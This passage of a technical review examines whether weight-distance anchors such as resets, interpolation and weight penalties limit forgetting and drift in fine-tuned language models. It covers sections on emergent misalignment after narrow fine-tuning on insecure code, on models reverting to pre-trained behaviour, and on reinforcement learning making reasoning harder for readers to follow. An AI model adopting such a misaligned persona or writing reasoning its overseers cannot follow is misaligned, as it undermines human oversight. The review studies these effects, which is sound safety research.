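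Under the local rule, KL should grow as fast as the squared distance if the weights drift freely in every direction. Kishino and colleagues attribute the difference to the many weight settings that produce the same outputs. The training data may also explain it. Pre-training text corrects any movement that makes the predictions worse, so the weights can drift freely only in directions that hardly change the predictions. Reinforcement learning lacks most of this protection because it corrects damage only when the damage lowers the reward.

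Their other comparisons give stronger evidence that distance in weights does not track distance in outputs. Two 410-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different random seeds differed by about 0.1 bits per byte of text, although they started from unrelated weights. The median difference between a model and its fine-tuned version was 0.40 over 66 pairs, even though fine-tuning starts from the parent's exact weights. The fine-tuned pairs came from other model families, so the comparison is loose. Rounding a model's weights to save memory gave a median KL of 0.44 with 8 bits per weight and 0.49 with 4 bits. The rounding errors are far larger with 4 bits, which allow only 16 values per weight instead of 256, but the outputs hardly moved further.

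It also matters which weights move. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) trains only selected sets of neurons in Llama models. Training randomly chosen sets left the model's predictions close to the base model's.

Weight distance tracks KL much more closely along a single interpolation line, where every point lies in the same direction from θ0 and only the distance changes. In WARP's measurements, KL rose steadily with α. Weight distance is therefore reasonable for setting the strength of one method, but not for comparing an Elastic Reset run with a KL-penalised one.

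### Weight distance and forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for the best predictor of how much a model forgets. Testing many candidates required thousands of trained models, so they used a tiny network. They first trained it on two tasks together, telling whether a handwritten digit is odd or even and recognising items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much clothing accuracy it lost.

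The digit task has many correct solutions because the network answers with a digit, and any even digit counts as right for an image of an even digit. Shenfeld and colleagues used five training methods, two with reinforcement learning and three with supervised labels. They had about 500 models per method, including checkpoints from the middle of training. For each candidate predictor, they fitted a quadratic curve and computed R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

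| Predictor of forgetting | R² |
|---|---|
| KL, averaged over the initial model's outputs | 0.96 |
| KL, averaged over the trained model's outputs | 0.93 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (L2) | 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values (L1) | 0.34 |

KL predicted forgetting far better than any measure of weight change, even though it was measured only on digit images, the new task. Some networks' weights moved a long way without forgetting, while other networks forgot after their weights had moved very little. The KL direction used in the usual penalty, which averages over the trained model's outputs, predicted forgetting nearly as well as the best measure.

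The result for the Fisher-weighted distance is surprising because Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher information on inputs from the old task. Under the local rule, this distance should give the KL on that task almost exactly. The network has about 536,000 weights, and a full Fisher matrix would have nearly 300 billion entries, so they probably used only its diagonal, which ignores how weights act together. The updates may also have been too large for the rule to hold.

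One experiment tested whether forgetting depended on KL divergence from the initial network rather than on the choice of algorithm. A network was trained with ordinary supervised learning on the correct labels calculated to be closest to the initial network's outputs. It forgot less than the networks trained with reinforcement learning.

The same study also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. At the same score on the new task, the GRPO models kept more of their old skills than the supervised ones. KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The comparison with weight distance covers only the small network, so it is suggestive but not conclusive for language models.

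Later tests of the KL result on larger models gave mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured KL and forgetting in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Higher KL went with more forgetting on one data set, but often with less on another. Each correlation rests on six points, so it has to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant, and chance could explain moderate values in either direction.

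InstructGPT also fits the KL result poorly, because a much stronger KL penalty didn't restore its reading scores.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap in weight distance. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with evolution strategies and with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies train a model without computing gradients. At each step, the algorithm makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to every weight of each copy, scores the copies, and moves the model's weights toward the copies that scored well.

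After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO. The score of the model trained with evolution strategies on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell about 10% below its best, while the GRPO model's score held steady. But the GRPO checkpoints covered a broader range of KL values, so the comparison is weaker evidence that weight distance predicts forgetting than it first appears. Much of the movement under evolution strategies was probably noise. With the published settings, each weight would move by about 0.002 over 500 steps even if the rewards carried no information, and random movement does little damage for the distance it covers.

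In the evolution-strategies run, weight distance, KL and forgetting all grew together. In the GRPO run, KL showed no relation to HellaSwag accuracy, but the model forgot so little that a relation would have been hard to detect.

Abdi and colleagues also credit GRPO's good retention to sparse updates, since about 95% of the weights changed by less than a millionth. Shenfeld and colleagues saw similar sparsity and traced it to bfloat16, a low-precision number format that rounds small changes away. When they trained in higher precision, the sparsity disappeared but the model performed the same, so sparsity is a doubtful explanation for the retention.

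*RAFT* (2026), a fine-tuning method that refines the data and adds distillation, preserved more of the general abilities of the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 than standard fine-tuning did. It also left the weights 12.6% closer to their starting point. But this is one comparison between two methods, and the distillation may have protected those abilities by itself, with the shorter distance as a by-product.

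Weight penalties can still work when they account for which weights matter. Benjamin and colleagues trained a network on eight versions of a digit-recognition task in turn. Penalising changes in the network's outputs on 1,024 stored examples preserved performance on the first task better than elastic weight consolidation, which penalises each weight's movement in proportion to its Fisher information. But the output penalty did worse than synaptic intelligence, a weight penalty that protects the weights that contributed most to earlier learning.

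### Small updates with broad effects

Emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning, is a hard case for any anchor based on weight distance. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts outside the training topic.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) varied how much of the network could change. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security flaws, either updating all the weights or using LoRA at several ranks. A rank-1 update, the most restricted, is the product of one column and one row of numbers. They then asked the models eight questions unrelated to code, and a language model judged the answers.

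They also estimated a "persona" direction, the average difference between the network's activations when it gives misaligned answers and when it gives aligned ones. The table shows the cosine between this direction and the change that fine-tuning made to the activations. A cosine of 1 would mean the two point the same way, 0 would mean they are unrelated, and a negative value would mean the activations moved away from the persona.

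| What fine-tuning could change | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 update | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| Rank-8 update | 7.4% | not given |
| Rank-32 update | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| Rank-64 update | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| All weights | 0.3% | −0.10 |

Fine-tuning all the weights changed the activations about 1.75 times as much as the rank-1 update did, but misaligned answers were about thirty times rarer. Drake and Eberstadt think a restricted update can't build a specialised circuit for writing insecure code, so training instead strengthens a general "bad character" that the network already represents.

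The pattern does not hold in every case. On the same data, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models showed little misalignment at any rank. When the training data contained openly harmful medical advice, fine-tuning all the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model made about 22% of its answers misaligned.

A low-rank update also need not be small. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses a rank-1 update with a scaling factor of 256 and a rank-32 update with a factor of 64. LoRA usually divides this factor by the rank and multiplies the update by the result, which would be 256 for the rank-1 update and 2 for the rank-32 update. So these experiments are good evidence that the direction of an update matters more than its rank, but weaker evidence about its length.

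Drake and Eberstadt tested the effect of distance directly by penalizing squared distance from the initial weights while training on the insecure code. As they strengthened the penalty, the share of insecure code the model wrote fell from 9.9% to zero, while misaligned answers stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%. These results do not prove that anchoring prevents emergent misalignment, because they applied the penalty to full fine-tuning, which had produced almost no emergent misalignment without it. Applying the same penalty to the rank-1 update, or to training on the medical advice, would be more informative.

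This problem is less serious for interpolation. A team that finds a fine-tuned model misaligned can move its weights back towards their initial values, which shrinks the harmful part of the update along with the rest. But the team can't take a small weight distance as a sign that the model is safe.

### What the papers on resets and merging measured

Few papers on weight-based anchoring appear to report how far the weights moved. Noukhovitch and colleagues judge Elastic Reset by reward, perplexity and benchmark scores, and Lin and colleagues judge interpolation by reward and lost skills. Ramé and colleagues measure the length of the update vectors and the angles between them, but use these to explain merging, not to predict drift.

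Luo and colleagues come closest to testing this. In their frozen-copy experiment, the nearly undamaged model had moved further from its initial weights than the badly damaged one.

This gap would be easy to fill. A team that runs resets or interpolation already has θ0 and θ in memory, so it could report the length of the update next to KL and perplexity for every run. With enough runs, that would show whether the results from the small network in *RL's Razor* hold for language models trained on a learned reward.

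### Reversion to pre-training

The initial model was itself trained from a pre-trained model. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to revert toward the behaviour they learned in pre-training, a tendency they call elasticity.

Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses data. When a model that has learned a large data set and a small one then trains on a little new data, its compression of each original set worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that set's size. If the pre-training data were a thousand times larger than the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned behaviour would degrade about a thousand times as fast as the pre-trained behaviour. The derivation assumes that the model learns all the data at once and that the data follow a particular kind of distribution. Real training only roughly meets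 these assumptions.

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned a pre-trained model on a data set in three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after each part. They then paired the checkpoints and trained each one in a pair to imitate the other's answers. The later checkpoint reached a lower training loss than the earlier one in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three data sets and three pairs of checkpoints.

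Some of these gaps are tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The loss also includes the entropy of the answers being imitated, so a lower loss could mean only that the earlier checkpoint's answers were more predictable. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that going back is easier.

The second experiment is more convincing. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The models that had seen the most positive data scored best at first, but their scores fell fastest and ended lowest. Scores also fell faster in larger models and in models with more pre-training. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model coming close to its pre-trained behaviour. It might also have slowed because the score of a model that already writes negative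 reviews has little room to drop.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual training examples and finds that most of the reversion comes from examples whose target answers differ sharply from the aligned model's own predictions.

Drake and Eberstadt saw a similar effect in activations. Fine-tuning the instruction-tuned Qwen model on either secure or insecure code moved its activations strongly back toward those of the pre-trained version, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.80. They trained on plain text without the usual chat formatting, which may have caused the shift on its own.

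If a few hundred examples can undo the effect of training on thousands, then fine-tuning moved the model's behaviour only a short distance from that of the pre-trained model. Ji and colleagues did not measure distance in weights. A model that regains its old behaviour after more training has probably not regained its old weights, and may even have moved further from them.

### The initial model as a stand-in for human text

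A policy that drifts away from the initial model θ0 might be reverting toward the pre-trained model, whose training text came mostly from people. Its KL from θ0 would then rise while its distance from human text fell, so an anchor to θ0 could keep the policy farther from human text.

The example of the plain and the gushing answer shows how this can happen. The initial model gives the gushing answer 10% of the time and the policy gives it half the time, a drift of 0.51 nats. If people also give it half the time, the initial model is 0.51 nats from human behaviour and the policy matches it exactly, so pulling the policy back to θ0 would undo the improvement.

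How closely θ0's output resembles human text depends on its training data. InstructGPT's initial model learned to imitate answers written by contractors. The policies in *Scaling Up RL* and in Zhang and Ba's maths experiments started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason by copying DeepSeek-R1's output. Interpolating one of these policies back to its starting point would return it to DeepSeek-R1's style of reasoning, which is a product of reinforcement learning.

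Machine-written answers are also common in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues had no worked solutions for their maths problems, so they sampled up to 16 from DeepSeek-R1 for each problem and kept a correct one. For the science questions they used GPT-4o. Even the pre-trained model may not be purely a model of human writing, because recent pre-training collections may contain text that aligned models wrote, as Drake and Eberstadt point out.

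A team can still tell whether training has moved a policy toward or away from human text by tracking the policy's perplexity on human answers, as Noukhovitch and colleagues did on Stack Exchange answers.

Interpolation also comes with a guarantee about this distance. If a policy takes a share α of the trained model's log probabilities and 1−α of the initial model's, then

KL(P‖π_α) = (1−α)·KL(P‖π0) + α·KL(P‖πθ) + log Z

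where P is the distribution of human text and Z is the sum over all answers of π0^(1−α)·πθ^α. Z is never greater than 1, so log Z is zero or negative. The interpolated policy is therefore never further from human text than the weighted average of the two models, and it may be closer than either. Suppose people gush half the time, the initial model 10% of the time and the trained model 90%. Each model is 0.51 nats from human behaviour, and the policy halfway between them gushes exactly half the time.

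This holds for any human distribution, but it doesn't mean that θ0 is the best stopping point. When the trained model is closer to human text than the initial one, a smaller α may move the policy away from human text. Interpolating weights is also only an approximation of interpolating log probabilities, and it gets worse as the update grows.

### Language drift in reasoning training

Reward and human text conflict most clearly in reasoning models, because a program checks the final answer but nothing checks the reasoning that leads to it. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies how reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR) affects the model's language. It defines language drift as the KL divergence from human text to the model, KL(P‖πθ), averaged over prompts. Perplexity reflects this direction of the KL divergence, while the usual penalty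 limits the opposite direction.

The first of the three results they prove is that reinforcement learning places no upper limit on drift. The proof constructs a policy that always writes the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the right answer. Mixing more and more of this policy into the initial model raises the reward and makes the drift grow without limit. The proof doesn't show that training follows this path.

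In the second result, supervised fine-tuning does have a finite limit, because the model must keep matching a fixed set of example answers. The limit can be enormous because it depends on the largest ratio between a text's probability under human writing and its probability under the training distribution. If each token of some 100-token answer were twice as likely under human writing, that ratio would be about 10³⁰.

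The third result, the most relevant to anchoring, is that loosening any cap on drift allows a higher reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't keep a model's reasoning readable without giving up some performance on the hardest tasks.

The theorem is much weaker than that conclusion. It counts the final answer as part of the language, and people sometimes answer wrongly, so a policy that never errs is infinitely far from them even if its reasoning is perfectly clear. If people get a problem right 90% of the time and the policy gets it right 99.99% of the time, the difference in final answers adds only about 0.6 nats of drift. Cutting the policy's remaining errors tenfold adds about 0.23 more. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but reply that on problems people can't solve, a model that wrote human-like wrong reasoning and then a correct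 answer would be using words with a changed meaning. That is a fair point about such problems, but it doesn't show that a model has to write unreadable reasoning to solve them.

Their experiments test readability more directly. They trained three small base models on GSM8K's school maths problems, with five random seeds each, using either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They cut each model's reasoning off at ten points, from the start to nine tenths of the way through, and had three small instruction-tuned models guess its final answer. The guessing models did not see the question, and a guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. In the table, a negative gap means that the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

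| Base model | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | Readability gap, best checkpoints | Readability gap, matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The Qwen model could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and their reasoning became harder to follow. Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift appears when a task requires behaviour the base model lacks. This would fit with *RL's Razor*, in which reinforcement learning tends to find the solution nearest the initial model, because even that solution may be far away on a new kind of task.

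With only three models, many other differences between Qwen and the other two could explain the pattern. Supervised fine-tuning also had an advantage on this test because it trained the model to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions. The readers are also a weak substitute for people. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all three have drifted from human language, and hope that averaging over them cancels the differences. They could have measured drift more directly by comparing the log probabilities each trained model gives to held-out GSM8K solutions.

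The Llama and Gemma models trained with reinforcement learning were also worse than the supervised models at reading one another's reasoning, even when two runs differed only in random seed. Each run seems to have developed its own habits. Averaging several runs could be useful if it cancels the habits they don't share, but it could also mix those habits and produce a model that is harder to read than any of the originals.

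Sullivan and Koller compare only supervised fine-tuning with DAPO, so their experiments don't show whether resets, averaging or interpolation would have kept the reasoning readable. WARP's gains on maths don't show this either, because GSM8K scores only whether the final answer is right, not whether a person can follow the working. In theory, interpolation should help, because the formula for KL(P‖π_α) implies that a policy at α = 0.3 has at most 30% of the trained model's drift from human text plus 70% of the initial model's. This reduces drift without setting a fixed limit on it, and the initial model's contribution may already be large if it learned its reasoning from another model's output.
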